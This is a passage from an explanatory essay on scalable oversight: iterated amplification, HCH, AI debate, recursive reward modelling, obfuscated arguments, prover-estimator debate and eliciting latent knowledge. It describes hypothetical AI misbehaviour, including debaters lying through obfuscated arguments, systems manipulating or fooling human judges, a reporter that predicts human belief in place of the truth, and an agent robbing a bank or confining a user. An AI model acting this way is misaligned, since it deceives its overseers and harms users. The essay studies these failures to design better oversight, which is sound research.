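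Christiano argued that act-based agents can tolerate a poor model of people, because even a very crude one predicts that the user wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent whose model is roughly right will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user can then correct its other mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a system might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and kill the user as a result. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would say. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the argument held for actions people normally take, but not for an AI that searches for the best-scoring action, because the search could find a very unusual one. Carey's point is more of a problem for approval-directed agents, which pick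 the highest-rated action, than for imitation learners.

Christiano instead thought the fundamental weakness was that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so the users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thought this might be achievable. A person could spend days on a decision that an AI makes in seconds, hand some decisions to other people they trust, and use other act-based agents as advisers.

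Steven Byrnes gives an extreme example of the problem in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of today's human supervisor couldn't rate this plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. Byrnes doesn't think amplification can solve this, but he wants to keep the idea of acting on approval. He compares it to a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values it. The man would love his hero's approval, but he won't trick the hero into thinking he is honest, because the hero he imagines would be appalled by the trick. Byrnes concludes that a mind can act on approval without trying to obtain it by fraud, though he has no plan for building an AI this way. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined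 hero if the hero's approval drifted away from what is actually good.

Christiano's own answer was to define what Hugh would say if he had as much help as he could use. Hugh answers a question with access to a machine that answers each of his questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He is in effect consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

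Suppose Hugh is deciding where to buy a house. He asks one copy of himself about each city he would consider, and each of those copies asks others about the neighbourhoods. Those copies ask others about safety, prices and nightlife. Each person only has to think about a small part of the decision. Even if each person consults only two copies, a tree with 20 levels contains 2²⁰ − 1 people, slightly more than a million. Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

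Nobody can assemble a million copies of Hugh, but a training process could approximate them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The developers train M to imitate Amp(M), put the improved M back into the procedure, and repeat. Suppose the person always asks M two questions. If M is useless at first, the procedure amounts to one person working alone. After M has learned to imitate that person, the procedure amounts to three people, and then to seven. If N people correspond to one round, the next has

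2N + 1

so after k rounds M is imitating a tree of 2ᵏ − 1 people. The process stops changing when M = Amp(M), which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger points out that a real model would reach this limit only with infinite data, infinite size and infinite training time.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues turned this loop into an algorithm called iterated amplification. They write H for the human expert and X for the AI in training. The combined system, Amplifyᴴ(X), consists of H and several copies of X. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁ from a copy of X. After k subquestions, H gives a final answer A. The record of this is

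(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

and X learns to go straight from Q to A. An actual person would be too slow and expensive to answer all the questions X needs for training, so a second model, H′, learns to play the person's part. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learns to predict the decisions that H made in those records.
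3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X learns to predict the answers from step 3.

H′ should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, not how to do a whole task. But it has to keep learning, since H will respond differently to X's answers as they improve.

One of the tasks in the paper shows how X's ability grows. X gets a list of 64 items, each with an arrow pointing to an item on the list, and has to find where k steps along the arrows lead. To take 40 steps, H asks X where 20 steps lead, and then where 20 more steps lead from there. At first, X answers at random, so H has to look up the arrows directly and can take only two or three steps. Once X learns to do this, H can use it to take up to 7 steps, and as X learns each longer path, the limit rises to 15, then 31, then 63. H never does more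 than combine two answers and look up one arrow. The combined system is slightly less accurate on each longer path than X was on the shorter ones, because it needs more than one correct answer from X. Critics of amplification worry that such errors will accumulate.

The procedure resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero uses a neural network to search through possible moves, and the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict the results of the search, which makes the next search better. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, amplification has no external standard of success, so a good answer is whatever H arrives at by combining the subanswers.

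After training, X doesn't have to split questions into parts. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own ways of solving a task, which may treat the problem as a whole. They consider this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient.

### Choosing a transit system

Their main example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. An AI that imitated human planners would reproduce the planners' judgements, which may be far from the best possible. An AI trained on how well transit systems had served their cities would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data.

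With amplification, a planner asks copies of X which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split into smaller ones. Comparing costs involves looking at construction, maintenance and disruption to streets. A copy of X can estimate the construction cost by finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. Comparing usefulness involves asking which groups of passengers each design would serve badly.

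The planner will still have to make value judgements. Suppose one design costs £300 million more and shortens the average journey by four minutes. She has to decide whether the time is worth the money, and how much weight to give to passengers who won't benefit for thirty years. X learns to make these judgements from her answers while it learns to forecast passenger numbers.

The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from. Christiano and colleagues see human organisations as evidence, because groups of people often outperform individuals despite having careers and rivalries to manage. Copies of X don't have these difficulties, and they can also work one after another. The comparison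 is encouraging, but the members of a good planning team can spend months learning about the whole project, while H may have to combine answers about parts of it that H has never seen.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small computing tasks. They replaced the human with a hand-coded program that split each question in a fixed way.

| Task | Example question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
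| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where do 40 steps along the arrows lead? | Take 20 steps, then another 20 | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is x, if x is defined as f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group this item belongs to? | Find an item closer to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, count the steps from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
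| Wildcard search | What do the entries matching 0??1?? add up to? | Add the total for 00?1?? to the total for 01?1?? | 10,000 |

A similar model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples. With iterated amplification, X learned the tasks from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, though it took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The program could look up simple facts, such as where a single arrow pointed, but nobody gave X the correct answers to the full questions.

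The most promising result for human supervision is the difference between thousands of calls and tens of millions of examples, because calls to a person are expensive. The difference arises because splitting a question is much simpler than answering it. Christiano and colleagues expect this to hold for realistic tasks too, but they expect such tasks to require far more calls, since imitating a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model.

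The experiments showed that the training process can be stable even though X is learning from a target that keeps changing and partly consists of X itself. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can break down realistic questions. They also chose sets of questions that already included every subquestion the program would ask, whereas someone training X to evaluate transit designs would have to anticipate what a planner might ask about them. Every chain of subquestions in the experiments ended in a fact that the program could look up, but some of the planner's questions end in her opinion of what a quieter street is worth.

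These experiments are eight years old, and their models were tiny by current standards. The follow-up Christiano and colleagues hoped for has been slow to arrive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among techniques researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Debate

Iterated amplification relies on a person to think of useful subquestions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose having two AI systems look for the important points instead. Both systems answer a question, possibly in the same way, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

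In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. The first system says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has nothing to add that it expects would change the person's mind. She then judges the debate using her own preferences, so she has to be able to tell which destination she would like more once she knows the relevant facts, but she doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant.

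A short debate can settle a question that depends on a huge number of facts. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, so the system also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The system then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, so a system that tells the truth throughout can't lose.

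Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it stays fast as questions get longer. By itself, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one system proposes an answer x to a question q, and the judge only has to check it, they can solve the problems in NP. These are questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?" With an opponent and more turns, the question becomes

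∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that the first side can make an opening statement after which, at every turn, it can answer whatever the opponent says in a way that leads the judge to accept. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

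The proof is only a few lines long because questions of this form are already a standard description of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy, since real systems won't play perfectly and a person may not judge as reliably as an algorithm. The honest side might also need an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this problem by describing debates in which the side with the correct answer has the advantage even when its computing time is limited.

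Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest program argued for the correct digit and a lying program for a wrong one, taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though an image counted as a success only if the honest program beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

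Accuracy fell substantially, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The liar was most successful when it claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the programs could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have ink. Honesty had an advantage in this game, but its size depended on what evidence the honest program could show. Neither program could misreport a pixel, and the judge had no prior opinion about the images.

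Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to people who are good at judging, or training people to judge better. They are also unsure whether a judge could follow a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side claims that the first mistake is in a lemma full of words the judge has never seen. The judge might be able to check a single logical step without understanding every term in it, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

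Debate and amplification are closely related, and in theory they can solve similar problems. To choose among 1,000 holiday destinations, a person who can only compare two at a time needs about ten rounds of amplification, as in a knockout tournament. In a debate, two statements can be enough, because a system that names anything but the best destination will lose to an opponent that names a better one. Irving and colleagues conclude that both methods also make similar assumptions about people: the judge of a debate has to find a refutation more convincing than a lie, and the person in amplification has to ask questions that will expose a false answer.

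### Recursive reward modelling

In both methods, other AI systems give the judge information about an answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose training a series of AI assistants, each of which helps people evaluate the next. The first agent, A₁, learns a fairly simple task through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A₁ then helps a person judge the work of A₂, which has a harder task. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling and describe it as a form of iterated amplification in which the AI learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

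Suppose a person is training an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel every time the system needed feedback would take a very long time. Instead, one AI assistant could summarise the plot, while others check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so a person can train the assistants directly. The person then judges the novel from the assistants' reports.

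The method assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. This is plausible for novels and research papers, which people often judge well without being able to write them. Leike and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They think it holds again if the system also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

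The person also has to ask for reports on everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the system isn't rewarded for writing a sensible one, and it may make the ending worse to improve something that somebody does check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to evaluate and another could look for omissions. As the series gets longer, the person relies on the assistants for a larger share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink as this happens.

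### Amplified oversight since 2025

Researchers now call this family of methods "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses the first name for debate, iterated amplification, reward modelling and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own work. It also relates scalable oversight to weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In scalable oversight, the weaker party, human or AI, specifically provides the reward.

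Google DeepMind uses the second name in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where it is more optimistic about improving the supervisor's signal through debate than about controlling how a strong model generalises from a poor signal. It currently bases this optimism on the theory of debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* summarises the experiments, in which debate has helped the judge when the AI systems knew something the judge didn't, but has otherwise helped little. It also notes that most research has assumed that AI assistants are at least as capable as people, and has not yet considered how to combine the strengths of both.

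*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument assumes that the stakes are low enough that no single mistake would be a disaster. It also relies on a new form of debate meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, which are so long and tangled that the honest debater can't pinpoint the error in them. If this form of debate works, it will remove one of the main theoretical objections to debate, but a person still has to judge the outcome.

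Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has taken a different direction. It wants to monitor a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. This would give developers evidence about a model that doesn't depend on anyone judging its answers.

### What the person still has to do

Amplification methods don't assume that people choose as the noisy rationality formula predicts, or even that they have utility functions. But the methods still treat people as weak agents, with limited time and knowledge, who can take small steps well enough for a long series of them to produce a good result.

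It may not always be possible to split a problem into small steps. Hubinger mentions that some problems might require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. He thinks imitative amplification could compete with other ways of building AI as long as a person can always break a hard task into easier ones. Only the people who supply the training data need this ability, and developers can select and train them.

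A person who asks good subquestions can still combine the answers badly. With amplification, the diner whose three parts care about health, taste and thrift could ask which of two dishes is healthier, which is tastier and which is cheaper, and get a perfect answer every time. If she then picks the dish that wins on two of the three, her choices will still form a circle. An AI that learned from her would learn the circle too, unless she noticed it and changed her rule. She might well notice, since one of her assistants could point it out, but amplification doesn't determine which of the three choices she should give up.

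Help also has to improve a person's judgements by standards she accepts. A planner's judgement improves in this way when she learns that a bridge will cost twice as much as she thought. It is less clear that help would improve Joe's choice in the cafeteria, which might still depend on the counter display after his assistants had told him everything about the cake and the fruit. Consulting more copies of a person won't remove her prejudices, because all the copies share them.

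Developers who use amplification therefore still need a normative assumption. They don't have to state it as a complete model of human error, but they have to choose whose judgement to amplify, in what circumstances and with what instructions. These choices are much shorter to list, and people can read and argue about them, but they can still determine the result. For example, the smoker's assistants will probably help her plan how to quit if she answers questions at breakfast, but may help her buy cigarettes if she answers them at midnight.

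## The view that amplification does not preserve what people want

Choosing the right person to amplify helps only if amplification preserves her good judgement. A million copies of a kind and sensible transit planner could produce a plan she would hate, if no copy saw enough of it to notice the problem. The process could also discard the knowledge that made her judgement good, multiply her errors, or lead her to approve a plan because she lacks information the AI has about it.

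### Groups that understand more than their members

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the notes he passes out make sense to Chinese readers. Searle denied that this is understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it, but he points out that if the room orders dinner, the man can't ask for the dish he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food.

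Christiano had described amplification to Yudkowsky as people who each live for one day, consult one another and never see the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, an agent's good intentions can affect only what it understands. If kind people operate the parts of a computer without knowing what program it is running, their kindness has no effect on the program. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help them either, since they couldn't tell when to use it.

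His test case is a series of people who each have one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He suspects that if the group succeeds, it will be by running an intelligent program that none of them understands. That program might search for whatever answers the group's members approve of most, and he would expect such a search to find ways of manipulating them.

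Christiano, whose replies appear between Yudkowsky's paragraphs, agreed that a group of aligned members need not be aligned. His case for amplification rests on the claim that misalignment comes from some process that is optimising for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a process, and repeat. On this view, a tree of transit planners is safe more because nothing in it is searching for a plan that would fool them than because the planners have good character.

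Amplification can introduce harmful optimisation without anyone noticing. In Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, a group asks two innocent-sounding questions, first what the user wants and then what behaviour would be best according to those values. If the first answer is that a smoker wants to be healthy, the best behaviour might be to lock her in a room without cigarettes and ignore her protests. Christiano thinks the group should instead ask what to do given its best guess about her values, because that question leaves room for the guess to be wrong and for her to object. The people in the group have to know this in advance, and he concedes that being sensible isn't enough. He expects this to go well mainly because he expects theoretical progress on which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

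A commenter on the exchange accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal, and that he was still struggling with several sources of it, such as ideas that spread through a group because they are good at spreading. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a group doesn't automatically share its members' good intentions. Christiano describes a condition under which it might, but doesn't show that anyone can meet it.

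The two agree that much depends on whether people can divide hard thinking into parts that they still understand. Another commenter could believe that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. A week is long enough to absorb what earlier scientists found and add to it. The same commenter doubted that any number of scientists could do it in ten minutes each without becoming "human transistors", who pass on signals that mean nothing to them. Christiano answered that a group could replace a flash of insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, as long as it could break down the easier job of checking them. He wanted to settle the question by experiment. He and his colleagues tested amplification on small computing tasks in 2018, but those tests don't settle it because a program did all the splitting.

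Yudkowsky sees promise in exact imitation, because an AI that copied a good person perfectly would have that person's intentions and no others. But he thinks perfect imitation is harder than superior performance, just as copying a Go master's style well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating the master. An imperfect copy brings back a problem from reinforcement learning. It is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He would have a stronger overseer inspect the weaker model's thinking for hidden side effects, and he said he would be largely convinced he was "doomed" if this proved impossible.

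### Knowledge that small pieces leave out

Christiano has a safety reason for keeping each person's piece of a question small. A long message might contain an "attack", his term for anything that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Short, simple questions leave less room for one. He estimated that a dedicated team could check whether 100 million randomly generated questions contained an attack on a careful person, and he would feel fairly safe relying on that many but unsafe with 10³⁰. If every question the group receives can be broken into pieces as simple as those the team has checked, an attack that would work on one person shouldn't work on the group.

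Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, pointed out that dividing a task among copies of a person could leave them unable to use some of what she knows. Someone who grew up speaking French and English can translate a sentence at a glance but can't explain how. Her knowledge is in the connections between her neurons, and she can only use it by reading the whole sentence. If each copy of her sees only one or two words, no copy can use that knowledge, and the group translates worse than she would alone.

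Christiano accepted this and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. It would have to relearn French from books or French speakers, as it would any other fact about the world. Christiano calls the person in this position an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only perhaps the billion most common short questions.

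Wei Dai's more serious worry is that helping someone well, like translating, depends on skills that few people can explain. The helper has to guess what a request means, notice when it is ambiguous, and weigh what the other person asked for against what they would mind. A group that sees requests in fragments might take them too literally without realising it. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals.

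Christiano classes the bank robbery as a failure of competence. By his definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what the user wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is, and he thinks a competent system would easily avoid this particular mistake. The distinction is useful for deciding which problem to work on, but the robbery is equally harmful either way. Wei Dai also doubted that the group could safely relearn helpfulness from other people. Showing them large pieces of a situation risks exposing them to an attack that corrupts the judgement the group is learning from, while showing them only small pieces loses the same knowledge again.

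The dispute therefore depends on universality, the claim that some modest core of reasoning can reach any conclusion if it has enough help. Computers make this plausible, since they can carry out any calculation by repeating a few simple operations enough times. Christiano imagines writing down a person's answers to all the simple questions in a giant table. If the core is universal, a group that only looks up answers in the table could become arbitrarily sophisticated with enough lookups. He hopes to find a core that also stays cooperative as it grows. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about an even chance that it will use a core people understand rather than a messier one learned from human behaviour.

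Universality about ability alone would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, and might even support it, because people who look up answers in a table closely resemble the man in the room. Christiano's later *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define a stronger property, "ascription universality", which roughly means that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a group had this property, nothing running inside it could know something that the group as a whole couldn't find out. Christiano thinks the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, has it. But the property concerns what the group can know, and the translator's group might know every fact about French and still lack her sense of which version sounds kinder.

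### Random errors and shared errors

Long chains of reasoning are fragile even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, all of them necessary, and a person gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose three copies of the person do each step separately and the majority wins. A step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

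3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 100 steps succeed is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. With nine copies voting at each step, a chain of a million steps would succeed about 99% of the time. Random error is therefore manageable for amplification.

These figures assume that the copies make mistakes independently. As with the chess players, a majority vote can't correct misconceptions that every copy shares. If all the errors are shared, the chance of success stays at 37% however many copies vote. If half are shared and half are random slips, a vote of three raises it to only about 60%, and a vote of a million to 61%.

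Christiano makes the same distinction for failures of cooperation. If he felt an urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million, a group of his copies could outvote the one who felt it. But if a clever argument persuaded him to sabotage the project, ten copies of him shown the same argument would all try to sabotage it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, looks for a form of debate that could tolerate some shared error. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her opponent, Bob, may overrule the human's answers to a small fraction of questions, say 1%. If Alice can still win, her argument can't depend on any particular 1% of human judgements. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power. But the error rate depends on which questions are asked. People may be wrong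 about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might learn to ask almost only those questions. It is also hard to measure how often people are wrong about questions that nobody has a better way of answering.

Copies of an AI model could be worse in this respect than a team of people, since they share the same training and weights. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI agents that do safety research and assemble the evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they rely on the same false assumption, they could all miss it 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way of combining evidence correlated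 in this way. They add that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. A second reviewer with the same blind spots would miss them too.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can avoid the fragility of long chains if the opponent can tell which step is weakest and go straight to it. In the debate about how many primes there are below a million, the opponent could always tell which half of the range had the wrong count. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when they ran debates about physics problems, with people as the debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, whose errors are very hard to find.

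Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. The honest debater has a quick test that proves the number has prime factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which neither debater can do in the example. If the judge picks a claim to examine, the dishonest debater splits it again. Almost every small claim the judge checks will be true.

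Dishonest debaters can do this without large numbers by repeatedly choosing subclaims that would probably be true if their answer were right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If they make 20 such subclaims in support of a wrong answer, about ten will be false, and the debaters won't know which.

A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics that had around 30 parts each when they were less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified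 by either kind of argument, and that the problem may also limit amplification.

Their explanation resembles Wei Dai's point about the translator. Experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence rests on concepts and instincts built up over years. The step-by-step version may be so long and unfamiliar that even the experts couldn't find the mistake in it.

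Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply by changing the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, singly and in combination. Alice then picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. At the end, a human judges one small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

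Suppose Alice claims that a large program works. She splits it into ten parts, and one of them has a bug that neither debater can find. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being correct, but gives the whole program no chance of working, since he is sure that one part is broken. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is fine and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she has picked the broken one and loses 0.9. On average she gets

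0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so the obfuscation gains her nothing. Bob never has to find the bug. He only has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with not much more computation than she uses, provided each claim has few subclaims. Their bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten.

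An honest Alice has a harder time. If the program has no bugs, Bob can still predict that it will fail while being wrong by only ten percentage points about each part. With 1,000 parts, he only needs to be wrong by a tenth of a point about each, which is far too small for a human judge to detect reliably. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. A program that needs all 1,000 of its parts has a ρ of 1,000. But if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

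If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. A revised version from July 2026 corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Barnes was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it doesn't help with the honest arguments that she and Christiano were worried about. The proof also treats the human's verdict on the last small claim as the truth. One reader asked what would happen if people always found gloomily worded claims less likely. Alice writes the claims, so she could word them cheerfully to make them seem more likely.

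### An AI that reports what people would believe

A judge who could ask an AI what it knows, and get an honest answer, would need debate much less. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is difficult to train an AI to answer honestly. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. An AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video the owner likes best. That sequence might keep the diamond safe, but it might instead let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera. The video looks the same in each case, but to predict it correctly the AI must in some sense know what happened to the diamond.

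The obvious remedy is to train a part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases, in the hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in cases too complicated for them to judge. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They differ only when the person would be fooled, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If the people who write the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator will score better because it predicts the mistake.

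This is a problem for amplification because better-informed judges only change when the two reporters give different answers. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and amplification work as well as anyone hopes and that AI assistants honestly help people understand the vault. The reporter could then simulate a person with those assistants, and it would still give a false answer if the vault's AI relied on something that even the assisted person didn't understand. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen because training a network to make good predictions may take much less work than doing the science needed to explain them. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less work to train than one that can also explain to a biologist why they fold that way.

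In this argument, the AI and the human are both modelled as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as where the diamond is and whether the camera is working, linked by their dependencies so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The human's net is smaller, and some of the AI's variables have no counterpart in it. The human is therefore a weak agent in the bounded sense, someone who reasons soundly but with too few concepts.

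One reader objected that the report defended modelling the AI as reasoning with a Bayes net but never explained why this was a reasonable model of a person. The report's defenders replied that they didn't think people really reason this way. They wanted a training method that works in the worst case, and a world where people reason with Bayes nets is possible, so a method that fails there isn't good enough. The reader answered that success with Bayes nets wouldn't guarantee success with real people. The defenders agreed and said they would move on to messier models once a method passed the simple test. The reader accepted the approach but was still wary of talk about the concepts in a person's Bayes net.

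The defenders are right about the negative result, since one counterexample is enough to reject a method meant to work in every case. The reader's doubt matters more to anyone who hopes to use a solution to find out what people want. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It is reasonable to assume that a person has a definite concept of such facts and that the AI has something corresponding to it. If Steiner is right about the smoker, there may be no variable in either net for what she really wants.

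### Teaching people instead of learning from them

Another proposal, from a critic of weak-to-strong generalisation, is for people to learn the AI's model of the world, at least well enough to make informed judgments of their own. The critic thinks it makes no sense for a stronger AI to learn values from the judgments of people who don't understand what they are judging. Under the proposal, the person and the AI could choose actions that both consider beneficial, even if neither knows how the other reached that view. Developers would have to build AI systems that learn in a similar way to people from the beginning, because otherwise it might be impossible to teach people the AI's model of the world. Another commenter replied that weak-to-strong generalisation isn't really an attempt to learn the values of weak agents.

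The protein example suggests how much work such teaching could take. Christiano and colleagues consider a shortcut called imitative generalisation, in which a computer searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that would most improve the person's predictions, and the person then adopts it. This might spare people from rediscovering everything through ordinary science. But the picture that predicts best may not include familiar things like diamonds and robbers, and then the person can't use it to tell whether the diamond is safe. A transit planner who adopted such a picture might forecast passenger numbers very accurately but no longer be able to tell which forecasts described a quiet street.

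## What a wrong model of human error costs

Any model of human error simple enough to write down will be wrong about some people. This does little harm when a learner with a roughly correct model still infers roughly the right preferences, as sometimes happens.

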